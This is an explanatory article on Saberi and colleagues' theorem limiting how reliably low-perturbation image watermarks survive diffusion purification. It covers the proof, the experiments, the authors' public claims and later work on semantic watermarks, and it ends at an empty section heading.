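# Mehrdad Saberi's theoretical trade-off between robustness and reliability of image watermarks

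## What the theorem says and how it is proved

A watermark that changes an image only slightly cannot be detected reliably after strong random noise is added, even if a good denoiser then makes the image look acceptable again. When watermarked and clean images are both noised and denoised, any detector must miss some watermarks, raise some false alarms, or both.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues proved this result in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2024). The seven authors, at the University of Maryland, posted the preprint on 29 September 2023, revised it in February 2024, and presented their poster that May at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They call the result a trade-off between evasion errors and spoofing errors. They use the words "robustness" and "reliability" for a separate theorem about classifiers that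 try to recognise deepfakes without relying on watermarks.

### Detectors and their errors

An image watermark is a hidden signal that an embedder puts into a picture so that a detector with the right key can recognise it. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which proved a closely related theorem at about the same time, describes a common design. The embedder hides a secret string of, say, 32 bits. The detector reads 32 bits from the image and reports a watermark if at least 23 of them match the secret string. The bits read from an unwatermarked image behave like coin flips, so 23 or more match by chance about 1% of the time. Requiring 25 matches lowers this false-positive rate to about 0.1%, but the detector then misses more watermarked images whose bits have been damaged.

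A detector can make two kinds of error. The *evasion error* is the share of watermarked images that it labels unwatermarked. The *spoofing error* is the share of unwatermarked images that it labels watermarked, whether or not anyone tried to fool it. Engineers usually call this the false positive rate. The theorem concerns the sum of the two errors, which is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a useless one. For example, a detector that labels every image watermarked has an evasion error of 0 and a spoofing error of 1, and one that decides by a fair coin toss has an error of 1/2 on each.

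Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. Zhao and colleagues follow this convention, but Saberi and colleagues reverse the labels in their introduction. The mathematics does not depend on the labels, and the names "evasion" and "spoofing" avoid the confusion.

### Two kinds of closeness

A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, 196,608 of them for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The *ℓ2 distance* between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists, treated as points in a space with one dimension per number. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the lists. Small changes add up, so if an embedder shifts every number by 0.01, the ℓ2 distance is about 4.4.

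The theorem needs a distance between whole populations of images, and it uses two. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the distribution of unwatermarked images and $\mathcal{F}$ for the distribution of watermarked ones. The *Wasserstein distance* $W(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F})$ is the least average distance by which one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other:

$$W(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F}) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_1,x_2)\sim\gamma}\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2 .$$

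Here $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing clean images with watermarked ones. If the watermarked images are altered copies of the clean ones, one such pairing matches each image with its own copy, so $W$ is at most the average size of the change the embedder makes. It may be smaller, because another pairing may have a smaller average distance between paired images.

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

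$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F}) = \sup_{E}\,\bigl|\Pr_{\mathcal{R}}(E)-\Pr_{\mathcal{F}}(E)\bigr| .$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The total variation distance can be large while the Wasserstein distance is small, and invisible watermarking depends on this difference. For example, an embedder might round every pixel value to an even number, while clean images contain even and odd values at random. A detector that checks for evenness will almost never be wrong, so the total variation distance is almost 1. Yet no value has moved by more than one step out of 256, so the Wasserstein distance is small. Adding random noise of several steps to every pixel removes the evenness, and because the two populations were already close, they now overlap.

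### Purification

Noise alone would leave the picture visibly noisy, so *diffusion purification* removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure as a defence against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The defender adds noise to swamp the alteration, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and then classifies the image. A low-perturbation watermark is also a small, deliberate alteration, so adding noise and then removing it works as an attack on the watermark. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

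In symbols, the noising step takes an image $x_0$ to

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent standard Gaussian noise on every pixel value. The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise is left). The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of signal variance kept, and it falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. The denoising step then starts from $x_t$ and produces a clean-looking image.

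### The statement

Let $\mathcal{R}^t$ and $\mathcal{F}^t$ be the distributions of clean and watermarked images after purification at noise level $t$. Theorem 1 of Saberi and colleagues is that every detector $D$ satisfies

$$e_0(\mathcal{F}^t,D)+e_1(\mathcal{R}^t,D)\;\ge\;1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;W(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F})}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right).$$

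On the left, $e_0$ is the evasion error and $e_1$ is the spoofing error. On the right, $W(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F})$ is the Wasserstein distance *before* any purification, measured with the ℓ2 distance in the pixel units of the diffusion model's input. The Gauss error function, $\operatorname{erf}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^z e^{-s^2}ds$, rises from 0 at $z=0$ towards 1.

With no noise, $\bar\alpha_t=1$, so the argument of erf is infinite and the bound is 0, which means a perfect detector remains possible. As the noise grows, the bound rises towards 1, the value for a detector that does no better than chance. A smaller $W$ also raises the bound.

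The theorem applies to any detector $D$ that classifies images as watermarked or not, even one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of both distributions. The detector may also have the secret key, since the same argument works if $\mathcal{F}$ is the images watermarked with that key. Both errors, however, are measured on purified images. The spoofing error in the formula is the false alarm rate on clean images that have been noised and denoised, which may differ from the rate on untouched photographs. The formula also has no term for picture quality. Replacing every image with a grey square would defeat every detector too, so experiments are needed to show whether purified images are still usable.

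### The proof

Begin with the detector. Let $E$ be the set of images that $D$ flags as watermarked. A purified watermarked image falls in $E$ with probability $1-e_0$, and a purified clean image with probability $e_1$. The total variation distance is the largest gap in probability over all sets, including this one, so

$$1-e_0-e_1 \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{R}^t,\mathcal{F}^t).$$

A randomized detector is equivalent to a deterministic detector chosen at random, so its error rates are averages of deterministic detectors' error rates and satisfy the same inequality. The remaining step is to show that the total variation distance on the right-hand side is small.

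Leave the denoiser aside for a moment and take just two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a distance $d$ apart. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of both. Each image becomes a round cloud of possible noisy images. Noise at right angles to the line joining the two centres is the same for both clouds and gives no clue to the origin of a sample, so the comparison collapses to one dimension: two bell curves with their centres $d$ apart. The best test cuts halfway between them. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

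$$\mathrm{TV} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, so spreading the watermark's signal over a million pixels doesn't help unless the total ℓ2 distance grows.

Next come the full distributions. Pair clean and watermarked images in the best way, the one that achieves $W$. (If no pairing quite achieves it, take one that comes arbitrarily close.) For any event, the gap in probability between noisy clean images and noisy watermarked images is an average, over the pairs, of the gap within each pair. Each of those is at most $\operatorname{erf}(d/2\sqrt2\sigma)$ for that pair's own distance $d$. Now, erf is concave for positive arguments: it rises steeply at first and then flattens. For a concave function the average of the values never exceeds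 the value at the average, which is Jensen's inequality. Hence

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{noisy }\mathcal{R},\text{noisy }\mathcal{F}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right] \;\le\; \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

This step replaces the distances of the individual pairs with their average, which can make the bound much looser. Suppose $\sigma=1$, half the pairs coincide and the other half lie 4 apart. The average distance is 2 and the final expression is 0.683, but the average in the middle is only 0.477. A watermark that varies a lot in strength from image to image may therefore perform worse than the theorem guarantees.

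The diffusion model's noising step multiplies the image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ before adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. This shrinks every distance between images, and therefore $W$, by the same factor, and the numerator becomes $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,W$. Saberi and colleagues leave this implicit. Their appendix equates the bound for unscaled images with the expression containing $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is false if read literally. The theorem is still correct as printed, because the scaling accounts for the extra factor.

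Finally, put the denoiser back. It sees only the noisy image and cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed. More exactly, choose any set of output images. The chance that the denoiser lands in that set is some number between 0 and 1 for each noisy input, and the averages of such a function under two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance. Denoising therefore leaves the total variation distance where it was or lowers it:

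$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{R}^t,\mathcal{F}^t)\;\le\;\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,W(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F})}{2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right).$$

Substituting this into the inequality for the detector gives the theorem.

That last step does not depend on diffusion, so any denoiser gives the same bound, as Saberi and coauthors point out. A better denoiser improves the image without weakening the guarantee, so progress in image generation helps the attacker.

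### A worked example

Take $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, so that signal and noise have equal weight. The square roots cancel and the bound is $1-\operatorname{erf}(W/2\sqrt2)$.

| Wasserstein distance $W$ | Least possible sum of the two errors | Least share of watermarks missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.617 | about 61% |
| 2 | 0.317 | about 31% |
| 4 | 0.046 | about 3.6% |

At $W=2$, the operator can choose how to split the minimum total error of 0.317 between false alarms and misses. A detector with 1% false alarms must miss at least about 31% of the watermarked images, while one with 16% false alarms might miss only about 16%. At $W=1$, hardly any useful detection is possible, but at $W=4$ the theorem allows a detector that most operators would be happy to run.

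The attacker can move along this table by choosing the noise level, because $W$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ enter the formula only through the product $W\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$. This product is the separation of the two populations in standard deviations of the noise. Lowering $\bar\alpha_t$ from 0.5 to 0.2 halves it, so the bound for a watermark with $W=4$ becomes 0.317, the same as for $W=2$ at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$. However, the noise then has four times the weight of the signal, and the denoiser has to generate much more of the picture itself.

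### Noise in a latent space

Many image generators run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. An encoder $\phi$ maps the image to a shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation, and a decoder maps the result back to an image. Appendix A.2 of the paper by Saberi and colleagues extends the theorem to this case. The attacker encodes the image, adds noise to the latent representation, denoises it and decodes the result. The same bound holds, except that $W$ is now the Wasserstein distance between the *latent* distributions of clean and watermarked images. The decoder needs no separate treatment because it only processes data after the noise has been added.

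The substitution can strengthen the bound if the encoder discards the watermark along with other fine detail, since this brings the two latent distributions closer together, but it can weaken the bound if the encoder is highly sensitive to the watermark and pushes them apart.

The experiments used a version of Stable Diffusion guided by captions, which another model, BLIP, wrote. This setup goes slightly beyond the proof, because if BLIP captions the image before noise is added, the caption reaches the denoiser without passing through the noise and could in principle carry traces of the watermark. The argument still works if each clean image and its watermarked partner receive the same caption and $W$ is replaced by the average latent distance under that pairing. Assuming a shared caption is mild for a watermark that changes the pixels only faintly, but riskier for one that alters what the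 picture shows.

### Where the technique comes from

Before the watermark theorem, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) combined Wasserstein distance, Gaussian noise and concavity to bound how far a classifier's accuracy can fall when its inputs drift, for instance because the lighting changes. Aounon Kumar and Soheil Feizi co-wrote both papers. The earlier method feeds the classifier a randomly perturbed copy of each input. If the drifted distribution lies within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the original one, the accuracy of this randomised classifier changes by at most $\psi(\epsilon)$, where $\psi$ is a concave function that limits the total variation distance between the noise distributions around any two inputs. For Gaussian noise, $\psi$ is the same error function as above, and the paper's appendices contain both the formula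 for two Gaussians and the Jensen step. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2023 under a new title, *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*.

The old theorem applies to watermarks if the detector's verdict replaces the classifier's accuracy and the watermark is treated as the "drift". It then limits how much more often the detector can flag noisy watermarked images than noisy clean ones. Noise that keeps a classifier's output stable under small changes also makes a detector miss them. On the theoretical side, Saberi and colleagues mainly added the noise schedule of a diffusion model and the observation that the limit still holds after denoising.

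The 2022 paper had already applied noise to defeat one kind of image protection. Other researchers had proposed adding small perturbations to personal photographs so that models trained on them would learn nothing useful. Kumar and colleagues showed that training on the altered photographs with enough added noise can guarantee a minimum accuracy on clean images, which depends on the average size of the perturbation.

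## The case that invisible watermarks cannot be reliable

A pessimist reads the theorem as proof that a determined attacker can remove any invisible watermark, because such a watermark changes the pixels only slightly.

Engineers can often stop an attack on a detector by repairing the weakness it exploits, but the theorem also covers detectors that nobody has invented yet. A longer key, an error-correcting code or a bigger neural network improves the bound only if it also makes the embedder change the image more. Keeping the detector secret or limiting how often people may query it doesn't help either, because the attacker never uses it. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* calls this a "no-box" attack.

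Attackers also gain from waiting, because a better denoiser lets them add more noise, which raises the guaranteed error. They can save a picture today and purify it with a model released years later, while the operator has no way to strengthen the mark in a picture already in circulation.

The team then tested whether purification can remove real watermarks without ruining the picture.

### The purification experiment

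In 2023 the team took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and watermarked them by several methods, using 64-bit keys. They purified images with a diffusion model built for ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. DwtDct and DwtDctSvd write the mark into an image's frequency components, while RivaGAN, WatermarkDM and StegaStamp use trained neural networks to embed and read it. TreeRing puts its mark into the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture. It cannot mark an existing photograph, so the team generated new pictures from captions that named the ImageNet class.

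The values below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen watermarked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Watermark | Average ℓ2 distance | AUROC at $t=0.1$ | AUROC at $t=0.2$ | AUROC at $t=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
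| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.876 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| TreeRing | 117.58 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

The researchers classify the first four watermarks as low-perturbation and the last two as high-perturbation. At a noise level of $t=0.2$, all four low-perturbation watermarks were close to useless, while StegaStamp and TreeRing were barely affected. With 100 images on each side, chance alone moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.04, so the results for DwtDct and DwtDctSvd are hard to distinguish from guessing.

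The distances separate the two classes well but do not predict how methods rank within the first. RivaGAN makes the smallest change of all the methods, yet it scored higher than DwtDct. These results do not establish whether the theorem itself forces scores this low.

Purification reduced picture quality somewhat. At $t=0.2$, the purified copies of the low-perturbation images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 26 decibels, or a typical error of 13 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Their structural similarity to the images before the attack was 0.72 to 0.75, where 1 means identical. The abstract's phrase "minimal changes" is generous for $t=0.2$, but DwtDct and DwtDctSvd had already failed at $t=0.1$, where the typical error was about 8 steps. The team concede that $t=0.3$ may alter images too much for some uses.

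The team tried to recover the mark by blurring the attacked image, compressing it as a JPEG or purifying it a second time before running the detector. At $t=0.2$, none of these steps raised the AUROC of any of the four low-perturbation watermarks. The theorem rules out full recovery by such steps, since a clean-up step followed by a detector is itself a detector, so the same bound applies.

StegaStamp did well in the 2023 experiment, but *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports that editing images with newer diffusion models leaves almost nothing recoverable of its watermarks, or of those from two other robust schemes, TrustMark and VINE, while the pictures still look good. This attack differs from the 2023 one, so the results are not directly comparable, but they fit the prediction that better image models help the attacker.

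### Why the errors are misses

In principle, purification could make the detector miss more watermarked images or flag more clean ones. In the experiment, it lowered the detector's confidence scores for watermarked images but did not consistently raise them for clean ones.

Purification can erase a watermark but rarely adds one, because images carrying any particular key are extremely rare among all possible images. If a detector reads 64 bits and reports a watermark when at least 42 match the key, it flags about 0.8% of clean photographs by chance. Purification replaces the random bits in those photographs with other random bits, so the detector still flags about 0.8%. To get a clean image flagged, an attacker would have to write the right pattern into it, which is impossible without knowing the method or the key. A watermarked image starts with nearly all its bits matching. If purification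 erases the mark completely, those bits become random, and the detector misses more than 99% of such images.

Lowering the detection threshold to catch the purified watermarked images that the detector misses also produces more false positives. If the detector accepts 33 matching bits instead of 42, it flags about 45% of the purified watermarked images, but also about 45% of the clean ones. If the operator leaves the threshold at 42, the false positive rate on ordinary photographs does not change, so the operator gets no warning that the detector is missing watermarked images.

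### Detectors that do without a watermark

If watermarks fail, one might instead train a classifier to tell real images from fakes by their appearance. Theorem 2 of *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* shows that if such a classifier can tolerate noise, its accuracy is limited even on images that nobody has altered. In the theorem, $\mathcal{R}$ stands for real images and $\mathcal{F}$ for fake ones.

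The detector first turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$ and then decides from the features. It is *(σ, α)-robust* if its verdict usually survives noise of size $\sigma$ added to the features. Formally, for real and fake images alike and for either verdict $k$,

$$\Pr\bigl[D(\tilde\phi)=k \;\big|\; D(\phi(x))=k\bigr]\;\ge\;1-\alpha ,$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the noisy version of $\phi(x)$. With $\alpha=0.01$, noise may overturn at most 1% of the verdicts of each kind. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the $\bar\alpha_t$ of the diffusion model.) The theorem is then

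$$\mathrm{AUROC}(D)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\psi-\frac{\psi^2}{2}\right)+\frac{1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2}{2(1-\alpha)} .$$

For Gaussian noise, $\psi=\operatorname{erf}\bigl(W_\phi/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\bigr)$, where $W_\phi$ is the Wasserstein distance between the features of real and fake images.

The lemma behind the watermark theorem limits the total variation distance between the noisy features of real and fake images to at most $\psi$. So at any threshold, the detector's true positive rate on noisy features (the share of fakes it flags) can exceed its false positive rate (the share of real images it flags) by at most $\psi$. The area under the highest ROC curve this allows is $\tfrac12+\psi-\tfrac{\psi^2}{2}$, which is therefore the upper bound on AUROC for noisy features. A robust detector gives nearly the same verdicts on clean features as on noisy ones, so it cannot do much better on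 clean features. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ and adding $\alpha$ allows for the few verdicts that change.

With $\alpha=0.01$, the cap is 0.83 when the noise $\sigma$ equals the distance $W_\phi$, and 0.69 when the noise is twice that distance. If the distance exceeds about 2.6 times the noise, the formula gives a number above 1, so it places no limit on the detector.

The definition concerns one detector with one threshold, but the result concerns AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The proof therefore needs the detector to be robust at every threshold, which is a strong requirement. For a single threshold, the same reasoning still shows that the share of fakes caught plus the share of real images passed is at most $(1+\psi)/(1-\alpha)$.

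The team tested the trade-off on FaceForensics++, a dataset built from 1,000 videos with manipulated faces. They used FaceSwap manipulations, which rely on conventional computer graphics, and DeepFakes manipulations, which rely on machine learning. They sampled five frames from each video, cut out the faces, and put different people in the training and test sets. They took two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16-BN, fixed the early layers as $\phi$, and trained the remaining layers on features with added noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 20. For each trained detector, they measured how much noise it took to change 1% of its classifications. The detectors that tolerated more noise had lower AUROCs.

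This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, since training on noisy data often reduces accuracy somewhat anyway. The theorem matters to the pessimist because the designer of a deepfake classifier has no control over the distance $W_\phi$, which the makers of image generators are working to shrink. A watermark's designer, by contrast, can increase the distance by changing images more.

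### The same limit for text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had already derived this kind of cap for text written by language models. Four of its five authors also worked on the image paper, and they thank Saberi for his insights. They proved that any detector satisfies

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(D)\;\le\;\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2},$$

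where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. Theorem 2 reduces to this formula when $\alpha=0$, with $\psi$ in place of TV. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of machine text with 1% false alarms requires 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as language models get better at imitating people. To estimate it, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups in human text with those in the output of GPT-2 models of four sizes. The larger models' output was closer to the human text. But sorting words into five groups discards most of what distinguishes two texts, so these estimates are only lower bounds on the true distance, which need not fall when they do.

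A watermark raises TV, possibly to almost 1, at which point the formula allows near-perfect detection. Paraphrasing is the text counterpart of purification. It keeps the meaning but replaces the wording that carries the watermark. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens (words or word fragments) several times, the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

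Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can use more than one sample. If the two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of $n$ independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The same mathematics applies to images and would help a platform assess an account that posts hundreds of them, but it is little help with a single forged photograph.

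### What the authors concluded

Soheil Feizi, the senior author, spoke more bluntly about the image work in public than he and his coauthors had in writing. In a WIRED interview, which the research institute TRAILS reposted as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks*, he said "There's no hope" about low-perturbation watermarks and "We broke all of them" about watermarks in general.

That second remark depends on a different attack. To attack StegaStamp and TreeRing, the team trained a classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unwatermarked images, then altered images until the classifier mislabeled them. The real detector often mislabeled them too. TreeRing's AUROC fell to 0.14, even though no pixel value changed by more than 2 out of 255. No theorem guarantees that this attack will work on future watermark designs.

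Feizi also told Tech Brew, for *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*, that the theory rules out reliable low-perturbation watermarks: "reliable methods won't be possible even in the future." In the same interview he said that watermarking provides "zero information". That quote follows a passage on faked watermarks, so it concerns forgery as well as removal. To forge watermarks, Feizi's team had watermarking systems mark images of pure noise, then blended the results into clean photographs, which detectors often flagged as watermarked.

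A detector's verdict carries information unless it is equally likely for marked and unmarked images. It is therefore still informative for the many pictures that nobody has tampered with, though it is worthless for a forger's picture if forgers can both erase and add marks at will.

Saberi went further in some other statements. He told The Verge that the problem is "theoretically impossible to be solved reliably", according to the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. He also wrote to The Register that the approach of Google and other large companies would not work. Yet the authors told The Register that they had not analysed Google's or OpenAI's systems, according to Inquirer Technology's *Study says watermarking AI images doesn’t work* (2023).

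*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* reaches the milder conclusion that designing a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". According to the paper, such a watermark would have to change the image substantially, resist classifiers trained to spot it, and withstand attempts to transfer it through noise from other marked images. This conclusion is compatible with "no hope" for low-perturbation marks, because the first requirement excludes them. But it is hard to reconcile with the statement to The Verge, which covers all watermarks.

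Mehrdad Saberi, the first author, is a doctoral student under Feizi. His website lists his papers but contains no opinion on the dispute. The closest he comes to one is in *DREW*, a later paper with Feizi and others, where Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2024) write that relying on watermarks alone "can be challenging in many scenarios".

They propose a system for tracing an image to its source in which the watermark only narrows the search. The owner divides a collection of images into random groups and marks each image with its group's code, lengthened so that a decoder can correct errors and recognise when there are too many to correct. Given an unknown image, the system reads the code and looks for the closest match within that group. If the code is too damaged to trust, the system searches the whole collection instead.

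## The case that useful watermarks remain possible

One can accept the whole proof and still think watermarks are worth building, for two independent reasons. First, the theorem limits marks that change pixel values only slightly, but a mark can change them a great deal without anyone seeing it. Second, even if determined attackers can always beat a detector, it may still catch everyone else.

### How TreeRing hides a large change

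TreeRing, which survived purification well in the Maryland experiment, is the main example of a large change that nobody sees. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed it, in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), for diffusion models that sample images with a method called DDIM. DDIM adds no randomness after the initial Gaussian noise, so the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same picture.

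To mark a picture, the operator takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which expresses the noise as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The operator then replaces the low-frequency values, which lie inside a small circle at the centre of the transformed array, with a secret pattern called the key. Finally, the operator converts the array back and runs the generator as usual.

To check a picture, the operator runs the generator in reverse to estimate the starting noise $\hat x_T$, and measures how far it is from the key $k$:

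$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\bigl|k_i-\mathcal{F}(\hat x_T)_i\bigr| .$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $M$ is the set of positions inside the circle. A small $d$ indicates a watermark. The check needs the diffusion model but not the prompt. The noise recovered from an unmarked picture is close to Gaussian, so the operator can calculate how often a match this close would occur by chance and use that to set the false positive rate.

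The method takes its name from a version whose key consists of concentric rings, each with a single value. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves the rings unchanged. Wen and colleagues found that much of this stability carries over to the recovered noise. They draw the ring values from a Gaussian distribution so that the marked noise resembles ordinary noise and the watermark barely reduces picture quality.

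The rings do not appear in the finished picture. Altering the noise leads to a different picture of the same subject, perhaps with a different layout, and a viewer has no original to compare it with. In the Maryland experiment, TreeRing's pictures were a distance of about 118 from their unmarked counterparts, roughly 20 times the distance for DwtDct's.

That figure is only an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, but the true distance cannot be tiny, because the theorem would then rule out the high detection scores that TreeRing kept after purification.

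### "High perturbation" does not mean visible

Reporters covering the Maryland paper often missed the difference between high-perturbation and visible watermarks. Tech Brew described high-perturbation methods as "actually visible watermarks", and the WIRED article that TRAILS reposted also equated the two. A reader of either article could wrongly conclude that the theorem rules out every invisible watermark.

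The researchers' terminology makes it easy to assume that any watermark that changes an image substantially can be seen. Zhao and colleagues define a watermark as invisible if it moves an image by no more than a set distance. TreeRing exceeds that limit in ℓ2 distance, so their appendix calls it a "visible" watermark, even though a viewer could not pick out the mark. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* notes that earlier work called low-perturbation watermarks "imperceptible or invisible", which suggests that the others can be seen. The word "visible" suits StegaStamp better, because Zhao and colleagues found noticeable blurring in its images and measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 decibels, compared with 38 or more for the other pixel-level marks they tested.

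ℓ2 distance is a poor guide to what people notice. Brightening a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels by 10 steps out of 255 moves it about 17 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, yet few people would notice without the original beside it. Brightness would still make a hopeless watermark, because ordinary photographs vary in brightness far more than that. A large distance lifts the theorem's limit, but the designer still has to find a signal that clean images rarely contain.

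TreeRing has such a signal. Zhao and colleagues ran eight attacks on it, including their own version of noising and denoising. After each attack, the detector still caught at least 99.4% of marked images at a false alarm rate of 1%. They concluded that researchers and companies should shift their effort from watermarks that are invisible in their distance-based sense to *semantic* ones, which can change the pixels freely as long as the picture keeps its content. They did not call this a perfect solution, and TreeRing helps only those who control the generator.

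### Limits on semantic watermarks

A watermark that the theorem does not cover may still be vulnerable. The Maryland team, for example, defeated TreeRing by another method. Later researchers have looked for limits that apply to semantic watermarks in general.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit that does not depend on pixel distance. They consider watermarks that hide a secret string of symbols, called a codeword, in a model's output. The detector must recognise the codeword after an attacker has changed some of the symbols, and it must almost never flag unrelated content. No detector can do both once the attacker may change more than a fraction $1-1/q$ of the symbols, where $q$ is the number of possible symbols. For bits, this fraction is half.

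If an attacker replaces every bit with a coin flip, about half the bits change, and the result is a random string independent of the codeword. A detector that accepted such strings would also accept random strings that had never held a watermark. Allowing more false alarms does not help, because a detector that flags a share $c$ of random strings must miss close to $1-c$ of the attacked ones. Its two error rates then add up to about 1, the same as for a useless detector.

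Francati and colleagues show that working codes exist when the attacker flips less than half of the bits. If an attacker flips a random 45% of a 10,000-bit codeword, the damaged string still matches the codeword in about 5,500 places, while an unrelated string matches it in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A detector with a threshold of 5,250 matches would have false-positive and false-negative rates below one in a million.

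The Wasserstein bound assumes that marked and clean pictures lie close together and that the attacker adds Gaussian noise. Francati and colleagues instead assume that the watermark uses a codeword and that the attacker can change its symbols independently. Their theorem does not establish how much a picture has to change before half its hidden bits flip.

Gunn, Zhao and Song recently built a watermark for Stable Diffusion that stores its codeword in the signs of latent values. When Francati and colleagues slightly cropped and resized marked pictures, about half the recovered signs were wrong and the decoder failed, though the pictures looked intact. This is a serious practical weakness, but it does not follow from the theorem, because cropping shifts the hidden symbols instead of scrambling each one independently. A detector that could detect and undo the crop might still read the codeword.

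Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, blame the step in which the detector runs the generator in reverse. They show that this step can stretch differences, so a small edit to the picture may become a large error in the recovered pattern. Write $L_{\text{gen}}$ and $L_{\text{inv}}$ for the largest factors by which the full marking and detection processes can stretch a difference, and $L_{\mathcal T}$ for the same factor of the edit itself. For edits up to a certain size, the recovered pattern lies within

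$$L_{\text{inv}}\,L_{\text{gen}}\,(1+L_{\mathcal T})\,r$$

of the key, where $r$ is an allowance for the errors that occur even without an attack. The detector reports a watermark if the distance is below its threshold $R$. Operators who want fewer false alarms must lower $R$, which leaves less room for damage.

This is an upper limit on how far the pattern can drift. The mark survives if the expression is below $R$, and may still survive if it exceeds $R$, because few edits cause the worst possible stretching. This shows only that the guarantee is weak, which is a lesser claim than the word "intrinsic" in the title implies. The Wasserstein bound, by contrast, proves that errors must occur. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume an idealised denoiser and exact reversibility, which may not hold in practice.

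Their experiments support a more modest claim. Stronger edits generally pushed the recovered patterns further from the key. Even a 5-degree rotation moved TreeRing's pattern despite its ring shape, although TreeRing withstood rotation better than a scheme with a square pattern. A stronger mark resists edits better but lowers the quality of the generated images.

Yeh and colleagues recommend a return to adding marks to finished pictures, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues advise. They say that such marks can be reliable while meeting strict fidelity targets, such as a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio. But that ratio is calculated from ℓ2 distance, so a minimum ratio also caps the distance. For a 256 by 256 image, a minimum of 40 decibels caps it at about 4.4. A stricter fidelity target lowers the cap, which strengthens the limit set by Theorem 1. Designers who follow this advice gain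 protection against rotation and cropping but lose protection against noise.

### Why certified watermarks do not contradict the theorem

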